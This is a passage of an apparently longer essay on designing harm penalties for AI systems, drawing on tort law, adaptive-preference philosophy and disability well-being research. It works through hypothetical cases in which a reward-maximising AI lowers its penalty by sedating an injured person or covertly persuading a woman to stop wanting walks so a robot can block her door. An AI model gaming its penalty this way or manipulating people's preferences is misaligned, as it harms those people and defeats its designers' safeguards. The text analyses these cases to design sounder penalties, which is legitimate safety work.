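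The 1982 reform abolished lost expectation of life as a separate category of damages, so English law now gives nothing for the dead person's own loss of future life. Certain relatives, such as a spouse or the parents of a child under 18, can claim a fixed sum for bereavement. This sum rose from £3,500 to £7,500 in 1990, and a 2020 order raised it to £15,120. Dependants can also claim the financial support they have lost. If a careless driver instantly kills an unmarried adult with no partner or dependants, the civil claim may be worth little more than the funeral costs.

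If courts require awareness, a defendant pays less for leaving a victim in a coma, just as for killing one. Wachtler admitted that under his rule a worse brain injury can bring a smaller award, but answered that the wish to match damages to the injury is really a wish to punish. Lord Reid had made the same reply in *West*, arguing that damages exist to compensate and that a defendant already pays less when an injury is so severe that the victim has only a year or two to live. Stolker also sees no fault in the law. He compares the complaint to the true observation that it is cheaper to crash into a rusty old car than a limousine.

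These replies are reasonable for the cases the judges were deciding. A negligent driver doesn't compare the damages to choose between breaking someone's leg and putting them in a coma, and criminal law can punish a driver who does. Defendants also still have to pay for financial losses. In McDougald's case, lost earnings and future care came to about $2.8 million, none of which depended on her awareness. Without the $2 million for non-financial loss, the defendants would still have owed more than half of the original total.

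A harm penalty based on felt loss doesn't include the cost of care, so sedating the person can reduce it to zero. An AI that maximises its reward compares this option with the others. Wachtler's argument leaves room for a different rule for such an AI, because he rejected a balance between injury and damages only in cases where the defendant had been no worse than negligent.

Assessing suffering and loss of amenity separately, as English law does, doesn't guarantee a larger penalty for the worse injury either. Suppose, with invented figures, that a paralysing injury counts as 60 for loss of amenity and 30 for suffering, or 90 in all. If the AI also makes the victim unconscious, the 30 for suffering disappears. The total then rises only if complete loss of amenity counts for more than 90. If it counts for 80, the AI would still reduce its penalty by causing the coma.

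The designer therefore has to set the penalty for permanent unconsciousness at least as high as the penalty for the worst conscious injury, including its suffering. Menzies's view that a person who has lost consciousness has lost everything is a reason to do so. The Singapore Court of Appeal likewise saw no greater loss for a living person. Leaving suffering out of the penalty would also remove the discount for unconsciousness, but it would give the AI no reason to avoid causing pain that leaves people's abilities intact.

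### Money that cannot help

The main objection to the English rule is that the money does the victim no good. An unconscious woman can't spend it, enjoy it or take pleasure in giving it away, and the financial award already covers her care. When she dies, whatever remains goes to her heirs. Wachtler concluded that such an award has no compensatory purpose, and a South African court similarly found no basis for one in *Collins v Administrator, Cape* (1995).

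One answer is that courts don't normally ask what a claimant will do with the money. A millionaire who hardly notices the award still receives it, and so does a monk who has renounced possessions. All five law lords in *West* agreed that how the money would be used was not their concern. Stolker replies that the millionaire and the monk could benefit from the money if they chose to, whereas the unconscious claimant can't benefit from anything bought for her.

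Stolker would ask whether money can still make victims happy, rather than whether they know what they have lost. His example is Jeroen Pielage, an 11-year-old Dutch boy with severe brain damage from a road accident in 1966. The defendant refused to pay for non-financial loss, arguing that Jeroen did not understand his situation. But Jeroen could still feel pleasure, and his parents wanted to buy a jeep to take him to the beach and perhaps build a swimming pool. The court awarded 70,000 of the 100,000 guilders they had claimed. Stolker objects to the reduction because it might cost more to make a boy like Jeroen happy than someone who understood the injury.

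Jeroen's case shows that the objection is about what money can do after an injury. The objection gives no reason to think that people have lost less when money can't help them, and some of those people are among the most badly injured.

The objection is much weaker against a penalty used only to deter, because nobody receives any money from it. Such a penalty is meant to influence the AI before it decides whether to sedate the woman or leave her awake, so it doesn't matter whether she could later enjoy a payment. If the designer also wanted the AI's owner to pay compensation, the penalty in training could be large while the payment was limited to care and whatever else could benefit her.

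In 1975 Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, separated compensation from atonement in much this way. A drunk driver had mounted the pavement, killed a mother and left her 14-month-old daughter in a vegetative state. The judges accepted that money could not compensate the child for her suffering, but they allowed damages as a symbolic atonement that the driver was meant to feel. In 1992 the court abandoned that reasoning and treated the destruction of the victim's personality as a loss to be compensated in its own right.

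Another argument in the dissents applies to deterrence as well as compensation. Reid and Devlin thought that a loss is smaller if the person doesn't feel it, whoever receives the money. If they were right, a heavy penalty for sedation would overstate the harm. A designer might accept some overstatement for the sake of deterrence, but it would also discourage sedation where it is useful, as in surgery. To claim that the penalty is accurate as well as effective, the designer needs to explain how people can lose something without minding.

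### Nagel's contented infant

In the 1956 Australian case *McGrath Trailer Equipment v Smith*, a brain injury had left the claimant childlike, and the defendant argued that damages should depend on what he felt. Chief Justice Herring of Victoria rejected that test and asked how far the injury had reduced the man's capacity to enjoy life. He held that it made no difference if the man now seemed content.

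The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a similar case in his essay "Death" (1970). A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, so he is free from care. Nagel thinks most people would call this a severe misfortune, above all for the man himself. Yet the man doesn't mind his condition, and apart from his size, it is the same as when he was three months old and nobody pitied him.

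Nagel answers that we see the man's misfortune once we consider the adult he was and the life he could be leading. If we look only at his present state, he has the wants of an infant, and somebody meets them. Nagel argues more generally that much of what is good or bad for people depends on their history and possibilities rather than on their state at a single moment. In his example, people are unhappy to discover that a friend has betrayed them because betrayal is bad for them, so it was already bad before they found out.

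Someone who thinks that only experiences can be good or bad for a person will reject this. On that view, the betrayed man who never finds out has lost nothing, and the injured man's contentment is good for him. But even this view doesn't support basing the penalty on his present frustration. He would have had decades of adult pleasures, and if those were better than an infant's, he has lost the difference even though he will never notice. Diplock and Kitto could reject this argument only by assuming that an ordinary life contains about as much misery as joy, or that a court can't tell which is greater.

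A harm penalty that follows Nagel would compare the man's life, for as long as the injury lasts, with the one he would have had without it. A penalty whose baseline resets each day would register no loss after the first day. Measuring harm by his current wants would also miss the loss, because the custodian satisfies all of them. Measuring harm against the plans he had before the injury would capture most of the loss, and so would measuring what he can still attain.

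Nagel adds that there is some doubt whether the man still exists. If the injury ended one person and left another in his body, a penalty that counted only the people present afterwards would include no loss, because the new person is content and has lost nothing. The designer can avoid settling that question by fixing in advance which people the penalty counts. The penalty then counts the loss to the adult who existed before the injury, whether or not he survived it.

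## Deprived people who report being content

Nagel's injured man is content because a brain injury took away his ability to want more. Poverty and discrimination can also leave people content with very little, although their minds are intact. Since the 1980s, economists and philosophers have argued over how much weight a government should give such contentment when deciding what to provide. If the government measures people's losses by what they want, or by how satisfied they say they are, someone who has given up hope of clean water or fair pay seems to lose nothing by going without. A harm penalty based on felt loss would miss that person's loss in the same way.

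### The fox and the grapes

In a fable that La Fontaine retold, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, can't reach them, and declares them too green to eat. In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster (1983) used the fox to introduce what he called adaptive preferences, which people form because other options are, or seem, out of reach. He was criticizing the kind of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them. In the title chapter, Elster therefore asks why the satisfaction of wants should decide what is just when a lack of options may have shaped those wants.

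Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book distinguishes two faults in the utilitarian view. The first is that if people's wants adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so the theory gives no guidance. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he adapts to going without them. For a harm penalty, the first fault is worse than a lack of guidance, because an AI that could make people's wants adapt without limit could do anything to them and receive no penalty.

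Giving up an unattainable wish can also be sensible. A singer who has lost her voice may decide to stop longing for the stage and work at enjoying teaching instead. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, collects the contrasts Elster draws between planning and the fox's change of mind. Planning is deliberate, usually raises the value a person places on what she can have, and can fit her wants exactly to her possibilities. The fox changes his mind without realizing it, by coming to think less of what he can't have, and such changes tend to go further than the circumstances require.

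These contrasts describe the difference but don't quite define it, and Colburn rejects three definitions he finds in Elster's book. Elster calls the fox's change "purely causal", but deliberate planning has causes too. He also suggests that the problem is that the change is unconscious, but hunger and tiredness arise unconsciously without threatening a person's autonomy. Finally, he suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas a planner's preferences are shaped by her wishes about her own wishes. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband strongly wishes not to wash the dishes, and also strongly wishes to be rid of such disobedient wishes. If the second wish wins, the definition counts the result as planning, even though that wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women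 very little.

Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence. An explanation of someone's preference is covert if it would stop being correct once she knew about it. In one of his examples, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people in the audience come to want ice cream. A viewer who learns about the frames may find her own reason for wanting some, or she may disown the craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain what she wants. Similarly, the fox can't keep believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that he believes it only because they hang too high. The singer, however, knows why she is changing her wishes and can keep changing them.

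Covert methods don't always rule out planning. Colburn allows that someone who has failed to change her own wants might turn to an expert in covert techniques, because the decision wouldn't be hidden from her. By that reasoning, a smoker could ask an AI to put her off cigarettes without telling her how, but the woman has made no such request of the robot at her door.

### Illness that people do not report

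Amartya Sen, the economist who developed the capability approach, was more concerned with poverty than with autonomy. One of his best-known examples comes from a health survey that a public-health institute carried out in Singur, West Bengal, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) gives the results. Sen pointed out that widows in the survey reported poor health much less often than widowers did. Because widows were generally more deprived, he took the gap as a sign that they had learned to expect little, not that they were healthier.

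Self-reports from one place after a famine can't settle the matter. Sen later made a broader comparison, which *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) recounts and tests. Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest lives of any Indian state, but by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with very poor schools and medical services, had one of the lowest rates. People in the United States reported even more illness than people in Kerala, disease by disease. Sen's explanation was that schooling and medical care teach people to recognise conditions that others accept as natural. A clinic can therefore make people healthier while increasing the number who call themselves ill.

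Data on individuals complicate this account. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2009 analysis by Subramanian and others, who found that Indians with no formal education were about two and a half times as likely as those with post-secondary education to report having been sick in the previous 15 days. Srinivasan and colleagues also found more reported illness among people of lower social and economic status in a 2014 national survey. In Kerala, however, a study of 1995–96 data found that people in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report illness than those in the lowest.

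So deprived people don't always report less illness than others. That doesn't refute Sen, because poor people could be so much sicker that they report more illness even though much of it goes unreported. To check this, researchers would need to medically examine the same people who answer the questions. Srinivasan and colleagues note that nobody has yet established how answers and medical findings relate.

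They also describe a change in how Indian surveys defined illness. In the 1950s, investigators relied on visible signs, such as spending at least 24 hours in bed or being unable to carry on normal activities. From the early 1960s, surveys counted a person as ill if she felt ill. A harm penalty based on the newer definition would miss a sedated woman, whom the older definition would count as ill every day. But the older definition would miss a widow who worked through her illness.

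### Women who did not think their water unsafe

*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of Nussbaum's 2000 book *Women and Human Development*, describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. They were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this, because they knew no other way to live and did not consider their conditions unhealthy. Then a government programme set out to make them more aware of their situation. By the time Nussbaum talked to them, they were asking the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When she asked what had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now." They kept flies off their food and washed more often.

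This programme would incur a large harm penalty if the penalty counted complaints, because it led women who had no complaints to protest, and they began protesting before they had the water. An AI with such a penalty would have a reason to leave the women uninformed, and perhaps to keep the programme from reaching them. Yet the women were happy with the improvements and would not have gone back.

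Nussbaum's other cases concern work and marriage. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She supported the children while her husband spent his earnings on himself. She didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She found the abuse painful but thought it was something women had to accept, and only later saw it as a violation of her rights.

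Nussbaum uses these cases to argue against two extreme positions. Subjective welfarism gives every existing preference equal standing, and so implies that women who don't ask for clean water don't need it. Platonism, as she uses the word, gives people's desires no weight in deciding what is good, so it would be irrelevant that the women in Andhra Pradesh approved of the changes afterwards. Nussbaum starts from an independent account of what a decent life requires, but counts people's informed desires as some support for it.

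### Judging by what people can do and be

The capability approach is a way to judge people's situations without relying on their contentment. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes Sen's remark that someone hungry, ill and without shelter can still score high on happiness by learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen would look instead at what that person can do and be, such as whether they can eat enough, read, or leave a violent home. The women in Andhra Pradesh lacked clean water before and after the programme changed their minds, so a capability measure would have shown the same deprivation both times. Heitzig and Potham's formula applies a similar idea to AI.

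Somebody still has to decide which capabilities matter. Sen declined to draw up a definitive list and left the choice to public discussion in each setting. Nussbaum proposes a fixed list of ten central capabilities as a basis for constitutional guarantees everywhere. Sen's approach has the advantage of letting people include whatever matters to them, but their choices may reflect adaptation to deprivation. Robeyns points out that a group raised to expect little may leave a capability off its list because its members think it unattainable.

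If a designer chose abilities by asking residents, two things could distort the answers. The residents' circumstances might already have taught them not to ask for much, and an AI that could talk to them before the vote might persuade them to leave something off the list. Settling the list before the AI has any contact with them would prevent the second problem but not the first. Nussbaum's list avoids both as long as nobody reopens it, but it can omit things that matter greatly to one person, such as a daily walk.

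Even with a good list, an assessor can go wrong by assuming that people freely turn down the options they don't use. Robeyns describes someone who has a capability but believes that it is unavailable to her, or that she shouldn't use it. Tania Burchardt found signs of this in a study of Britons born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. An AI could exploit the assessor's assumption by leaving a woman every option while convincing her that none was for people like her.

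It is uncertain how common such adaptation is. Robeyns considers it real, but cites David Clark's conclusion that the evidence from developing countries gives it only limited support. The case for a capability-based penalty doesn't depend on how many poor people have already adapted in this way, because an AI with an incentive to lower people's hopes could make adaptation much more common.

### The charge of paternalism

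Critics often object that outsiders should not tell poor women what to want. Nussbaum reports that feminists who question women's satisfaction with their lives are accused of brainwashing and totalitarianism. She replies in part that liberal thinkers such as Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill also believed that injustice and habit could distort people's wishes. Intimidation can teach people not to value their basic liberties, and deferring to their wishes then does little for democracy.

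Her main reply is that the political goal is capability, not its exercise. A government should make sure that a woman can see a doctor or look for a better job, and then leave the decision to her. But in an article version of the chapter, Nussbaum (2001) says that this avoids paternalism only "to some extent". Her list includes practical reason, by which she means a critical kind of reasoning that plays little part in many people's lives. A community that valued obedience more than critical reflection could still object to her list.

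The reply works better for a harm penalty than for a government programme, because the penalty only discourages the AI from taking options away. The robot has to keep the woman's doorway clear, but it doesn't have to persuade her to go for a walk.

A capability-based penalty is still somewhat paternalistic when people are glad to give up an option. If the woman asks the robot to store crates against a balcony door she never uses, the penalty would count the loss of access even though she freely accepted it. If the designer lets her consent cancel the penalty, the robot has an incentive to get her consent by changing what she wants, and the designer then needs a way to tell which preferences to trust.

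### Whether the preferences changed

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, doubts that the people in these stories had changed their preferences at all. Baber separates desires, which people feel as cravings, from preferences, which are dispositions to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. The fox stops craving the grapes, but he would jump for them if they came within reach, so he preferred them all along. From best to worst, his ranking is:

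1. grapes and no frustration
2. no grapes and no frustration
3. no grapes and frustration

Jayamma ranks her options in the same way, with a better job at the top. On Baber's reading, Jayamma has looked at how life goes for women like her, concluded with good reason that she can't do better, and spared herself pointless anger. Baber also complains that Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what rights she believed she had. The women in Andhra Pradesh would have chosen clean water all along if they had known enough about their options, and the programme gave them information.

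This account seems to fit the fox and Jayamma at least as well as the view that their preferences had changed, since neither ever turned down the better option. On both accounts, we would expect the women in Andhra Pradesh to ask for better conditions once they knew more, as they did. A penalty based on present contentment fails on either account, because Jayamma still lacks the job she would prefer.

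Baber's ranking also shows that an AI can reduce someone's loss by calming her down, but can't eliminate it. Suppose the woman values her walk at 6 and an afternoon with a book at 4, or only 3 if she spends it fretting about the walk. If the robot blocks her door and she frets, she loses 3. If the robot soothes her, she still loses 2 by missing the walk. The smaller penalty is fair because soothing her does her some good.

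A designer could test for such a loss by moving the crates and seeing whether she goes out. This would reveal the loss if the robot had only dulled her longing, but not if it had changed her so thoroughly that she would stay in even with an open door and full information. By Baber's definition, her preference would then really have changed, and a penalty based on her present preferences would record no loss when the robot blocked the door again.

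### Preferences that people would stand by

In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey defends a kind of adaptation that he traces to the ancient Stoics and Epicureans. Holding on to a wish that has little chance of coming true brings disappointment and anxiety, so people are often wise to let it go. He notes that even Nussbaum accepts that adults are better off having given up a childhood wish to fly. Breakey distinguishes such adaptation from the fox's false belief that the grapes are sour, and from learned helplessness, in which a person still wants something but stops trying because nothing she does has ever helped.

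A penalty that counts thwarted attempts would miss people with learned helplessness, who stop trying but are as unhappy as before. Breakey suggests that helplessness also shows the limits of adaptation. If people can't become content with having no control over their lives, some control may be a basic need, which would make it a good candidate for any list of essential abilities.

Donald Bruckner, whose argument Breakey discusses, defends adaptive preferences more broadly. He counts such a preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, wherever it came from. Breakey supports this with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child, hoping to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult, she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would do her real harm. Her parents' motives don't make her enjoyment less valuable to her now.

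Amy's case is a good reason to respect people's current preferences, even when they came about through mistreatment, but it doesn't excuse what the parents did. A harm penalty has to account for both points. Once a robot has persuaded a woman to love staying in, forcing her outdoors would wrong her again, but persuading her should not reduce the robot's penalty.

Dale Dorsey goes further and calls adaptation a red herring. He argues that if anything is wrong with the preferences in the usual examples, it isn't that they are adaptive. The childhood wish to fly supports his view, since people who give it up have adapted to a limit and nobody thinks they have gone wrong. His point is compatible with the capability approach, which measures the lack of water regardless of how people came to accept it. But what is wrong with a preference may not determine what an AI should be penalised for. For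 example, two women may have the same harmless liking for books, one because her tastes changed with age and the other because a robot changed them so that it could use her doorway.

### An appeal to basic flourishing

Serene Khader also rejects Elster's account, but she keeps the term. According to the review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she defines an adaptive preference by three conditions:

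1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that do not favour flourishing.
3. People believe that she might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

Khader doesn't require the preference to be unconscious or irrational, and she avoids saying that bad conditions caused it, because she doesn't want to portray poor women as mere victims. She leaves "flourishing" vague so that aid workers can work out the details with the people concerned. This is her answer to the charge of paternalism, although she admits that people who still reject flourishing after such discussions are a hard case for her.

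She also warns outsiders against three mistakes. They may treat a choice among bad options as a sign of what someone really wants, which is close to Baber's complaint about Jayamma. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused her husband. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation, an error that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks people also make about disability. The reviewer replies that in some of Khader's cases the problem is only with the options people face, not with their preferences, so it is unclear why anyone should call those preferences adaptive.

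### One induced preference and five tests

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) is an early link between this literature and AI. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, considers whether AI systems should serve the preferences that people reveal through their behaviour. One of his objections, taken from Sen, is that deprived people may want less because they have adapted to deprivation. An AI that learned from their choices would rely on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. He sees more promise in measures of people's interests, including capability-based ones, but adds that designers would still need principles for weighing one person's interests against another's.

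Gabriel is concerned with preferences that hardship shaped before the AI arrived. The designer of a harm penalty must also consider preferences that the AI produces. Suppose the delivery robot will need the woman's doorway all winter, and its penalty depends on how much she minds. During the autumn, it tells her true stories about icy pavements and praises her afternoons with a book, but never mentions its plan. By December she no longer cares for walks, so the robot incurs little penalty when it blocks her door with crates.

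| Whose test | What decides the matter | Result for her new preference |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Whether she went off walks because she thought them out of reach | Not adaptive, since the door was open when she changed her mind |
| Colburn | Whether the explanation could survive her knowing it | Suspect, if the stories worked only because she didn't know the plan |
| Khader | Whether it conflicts with basic flourishing and arose in bad conditions | Not adaptive, since a winter of reading is compatible with a decent life |
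| Bruckner | Whether she would endorse it on reflection | Rational, if the persuasion was thorough enough |
| Baber | Whether she would still choose a walk if she could, with full information | No real change if the robot only dulled her longing, but a new preference if she would stay in anyway |

Elster's test depends on the order of events. If the robot had blocked the door first and waited for her to lose interest in walks, she would have been in the fox's position. Because the robot persuaded her first, her change of preference doesn't meet the definition. Elster also objects that the source of an adaptive change lies outside the person. That objection would apply to the robot's stories, but also to honest advice from a friend.

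Khader's test would cover a robot that persuaded the woman to stop eating properly or to give up her friends. But under Khader's third condition, a harmful preference would no longer meet the definition if an AI fixed it so firmly that nobody could hope to change it. Robeyns quotes another version of the condition from Khader's book, which requires that the person would not have formed the preference in good circumstances. That version would still cover the fixed preference, because making a preference permanent doesn't change whether she would have formed it in those circumstances.

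A designer might use one of these tests to decide which changes of preference may lower the penalty, but the robot would then look for changes that pass. Under Khader's test, it could take away any number of small pleasures. Under Bruckner's, it could lower its penalty by persuading people so thoroughly that they endorsed the result, and much the same is true of Baber's. To pass Colburn's test, it would have to persuade the woman in a way that still worked when she knew what it was doing. It could tell her that it wanted her doorway for the winter and explain why she might enjoy staying in. If she agreed, she would at least know what she was giving up and why the robot was asking.

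That makes Colburn's test the most promising of the five, but it is hard to apply. Someone has to work out whether the woman would have changed her mind had she known the robot's plan, and the robot shouldn't be the judge of that. The designer could have a person tell her about the plan afterwards and see whether she still prefers her book. If she does, she may have found reasons of her own, like the cinemagoer who learns about the hidden frames and still wants ice cream. Or she may have spent so long indoors that she can no longer picture the alternative.

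A capability-based penalty doesn't require this judgement once the robot blocks the door. Colburn's test would be more useful if the robot persuaded her but never stacked the crates. A capability measure would not detect the persuasion, but the test could still show that the robot's influence was covert.

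## People who adapt to a disability that someone else caused

In the ten-day example, an injury that stopped the woman from walking added no more to the robot's penalty than blocking her door every day. In real life she would live with the injury for decades, and in time she might say that her life was going well. Many disabled people say this, and rate their lives more highly than others expect. Both of the better ways of measuring loss may therefore overstate the harm. The woman formed her pre-action preferences without knowing what life with the injury is like, and a list of essential capabilities may class her as badly off when she isn't. But if the designer uses her later contentment instead, the robot gets only a small penalty for disabling her.

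### How disabled people rate their lives

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% reported a good or excellent quality of life, though most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. Nearly half gave a lower rating, and the figure doesn't measure what people had lost through disability. The gap between disabled people's views and outsiders' views is clearer when both groups rate the same condition. Gill's *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (1999), an advocacy document, reports that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency staff expected that they would.

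Patients may be exaggerating, or healthy people may be guessing badly. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested both explanations in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. They studied 49 people with kidney failure, who spent about three hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that filtered their blood. Each patient was matched with a healthy person of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, and they rated their mood just before each beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant), so nobody had to remember or sum up a whole week. Afterwards, the healthy group imagined being long-term dialysis patients, and the patients imagined never having had kidney disease.

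| Source of the estimate | Mood without kidney disease | Mood on dialysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from both groups during the week | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Patients imagining a healthy life | 1.16 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Healthy people imagining dialysis | 0.83 | −0.38 | 1.21 |

The measured difference of 0.13 is small enough to be due to chance. Healthy people expected a difference about nine times as large. They thought their average mood on dialysis would be unpleasant, but the patients' average mood was pleasant.

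Riis and colleagues attribute most of this error to a failure to foresee how much people adapt. Another common explanation is that people imagining an illness focus only on what it would change, though Riis and colleagues cite evidence against this. Healthy people also remembered their own week as worse than they had reported at the time, so they may start from too low a point when they imagine someone else's life. The patients also overestimated the effect of their illness, though by less, perhaps because they were imagining the pleasure of getting well, which would fade.

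Patients' ratings can also understate a loss. Someone whose standards have dropped may call a feeling "very pleasant" that she would once have called "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues couldn't rule this out but doubted it, because the gap between patients and the public had persisted on scales with more clearly defined points. Patients might also pretend to be happier than they are for the sake of the people who look after them. They would then be expected to describe their week as better than their answers to the beeps, but the two averages were the same. A more serious limit is that people value things other than mood, including achievement and identity. A violinist who loses the use of a hand may be as cheerful as before and still have lost what she cared about most.

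### Following people from before the disability

The dialysis study compared patients with other people, not with themselves before they fell ill. Two nationally representative surveys allow a before-and-after comparison because they questioned the same people repeatedly. One followed 679 people who became disabled, for an average of about seven years before the onset and seven years after. The other followed 272 people for a shorter time. People's happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little afterwards.

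Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, also followed people over time but found much more recovery. They estimated that people regained roughly 30% to 50% of the well-being they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was.

These results conflict less with the dialysis study than they seem to. Riis and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 in average mood, nearly half a standard deviation in their sample, so they could have missed a drop at the lower end of the range in the two surveys. Kidney failure may also be easier to adapt to than some other conditions. People evidently adapt more than outsiders predict, but many don't adapt completely.

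How well someone adapts also depends on temperament. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) used data on 307 people who became disabled and whose personalities researchers had already measured. After four years of disability, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied with life than moderately disagreeable ones. If a harm penalty depended on later satisfaction, an AI that had to injure one of two people would expect a smaller penalty for injuring the more agreeable one.

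The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "continuity test" has a similar fault. Under it, people count as disadvantaged, and so entitled to compensation, only if they consider themselves disadvantaged. Begon (2021) points out in *Disadvantage, disagreement, and disability* that the state would then give different amounts of help to people in identical situations. If people often misjudge their own circumstances, the state would also fail to help many who deserve it.

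### Whether contentment is a sign of adaptation

A disabled person's contentment can be dismissed as an adaptive preference. Barnes objects to this in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), and *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) reconstructs her argument against Nussbaum's version of the capability approach. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes bodily health and bodily integrity, so on Barnes's reading a physically disabled person lacks at least one of them. Her life then can't be as good as an otherwise similar life without the disability. If she prefers her life as it is, she prefers something worse because better options are closed to her, so under the theory her preference is adaptive and carries no weight.

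This reasoning appears circular. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures can agree on what belongs on the list, but she counts only the views of people with reliable preferences, and their preferences count as reliable because they value what is on the list. A woman's report that she flourishes without being able to walk could never count as evidence that walking is inessential. The theorist can dismiss her view as adaptive only by assuming that her disability is bad for her, which she denies.

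*What are Adaptive Preferences?* separates two meanings of the term. A preference can be a poor guide to a person's own interests, as the fox's was, or to what others owe her. A widow who gives her food to her children may be choosing sensibly given what she values, but her choice doesn't entitle the state to leave her hungry. A theorist can therefore set aside a person's contentment when deciding what she is owed, without calling her irrational. Likewise, if the woman says after her injury that she is happy, the designer of a harm penalty can believe her and still refuse to let her happiness reduce the penalty.

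In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo argues that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences, one concerned with autonomy and the other with well-being, supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives. His conclusion is close to Barnes's, but he reaches it by a different argument.

In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes (2016) argues from history that ignoring a marginalised group's account of its own well-being has often led to errors that hurt vulnerable people. Her examples are how others treated what gay people said about their lives in the 1950s and what transgender people said about theirs in the 1980s. She concludes only that others need very good reasons to say that disability activists are systematically wrong, not that the activists are infallible.

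This is a strong reason to believe people who say their lives are good. It is a weaker reason to believe that they would have been no better off without the disability, because nobody experiences both lives. The dialysis patients seem to have overestimated how happy they would have been if healthy, and other people could just as easily underestimate it.

### Disabling someone who will adapt

In *The Minority Body*, her book on physical disability, Barnes defends what she calls the mere-difference view, that being disabled, like being gay or male, doesn't by itself make a person's life go worse. The opposing bad-difference view is that disability lowers well-being, and would do so even without prejudice and social barriers. Barnes accepts that disability has drawbacks. She has limited mobility herself, and says she would be at a disadvantage in running and lifting in any society. But she denies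 that having fewer options always means having a worse life. Nobody assumes that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a better life than other people just because he has more physical ability.

Critics reply that if disability were a mere difference, it would be permissible to cause it. Barnes rejected this inference in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (2014). In one of her cases, a worker plays carelessly with a laser after hours and blinds a colleague. Even if blind people live as well as sighted people, Barnes can condemn the worker on two grounds. The colleague has to adjust to being blind, which may be painful and slow, and nobody should interfere in another person's life without justification, even if the interference doesn't change that person's well-being.

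In *Disability, Transition Costs, and the Things That Really Matter*, Ness and Barclay (2023) use empirical evidence to examine what transition costs consist of. They conclude that the complexity of these costs supports Barnes's claim that causing disability can be wrong even if disability is just one way of being different.

*Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* denies that Barnes's replies defeat the objection. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* agrees with Barnes that inflicting disability is wrong, but argues that transition costs and non-interference don't explain why in several cases. Transition costs are hard to apply to an unborn child, because a child disabled before birth has no earlier way of life to give up.

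Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu raised a different case, which Barnes quotes in her reply. Someone unknowingly risks becoming disabled, and a bystander who could easily prevent it does nothing. The bystander hasn't interfered with anyone, so the second ground doesn't apply. Barnes answers that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not, so a bystander who must prevent other serious harms must prevent this one too. The case matters less for a harm penalty, because a penalty measured against inaction wouldn't count a failure to act, whatever the harm.

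Kahane and Savulescu also think that people object to all such cases for one reason, the effect of disability on well-being, and that Barnes offers only a collection of separate reasons. Barnes sees no need for a single reason, because the cases differ in consent, stigma and the relationship between those involved. She also allows that causing severe cognitive disability would be seriously wrong, because it could destroy a person's projects and much of what that person values about themselves. Her defence of disabled lives therefore does not excuse an AI that leaves an adult with the mind of an infant, as the accident does in Nagel's example.

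It seems right that disabling someone can be wrong for several reasons, but a harm penalty has to turn them into a number. Transition costs are easy to include because they are losses of well-being over time. Unjustified interference is harder to include because, as Barnes argues, it can be wrong even when well-being stays the same. A designer could add a fixed penalty for any lasting change to a person's body made without their consent, or forbid such changes outright.

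### Pricing an injury before it happens

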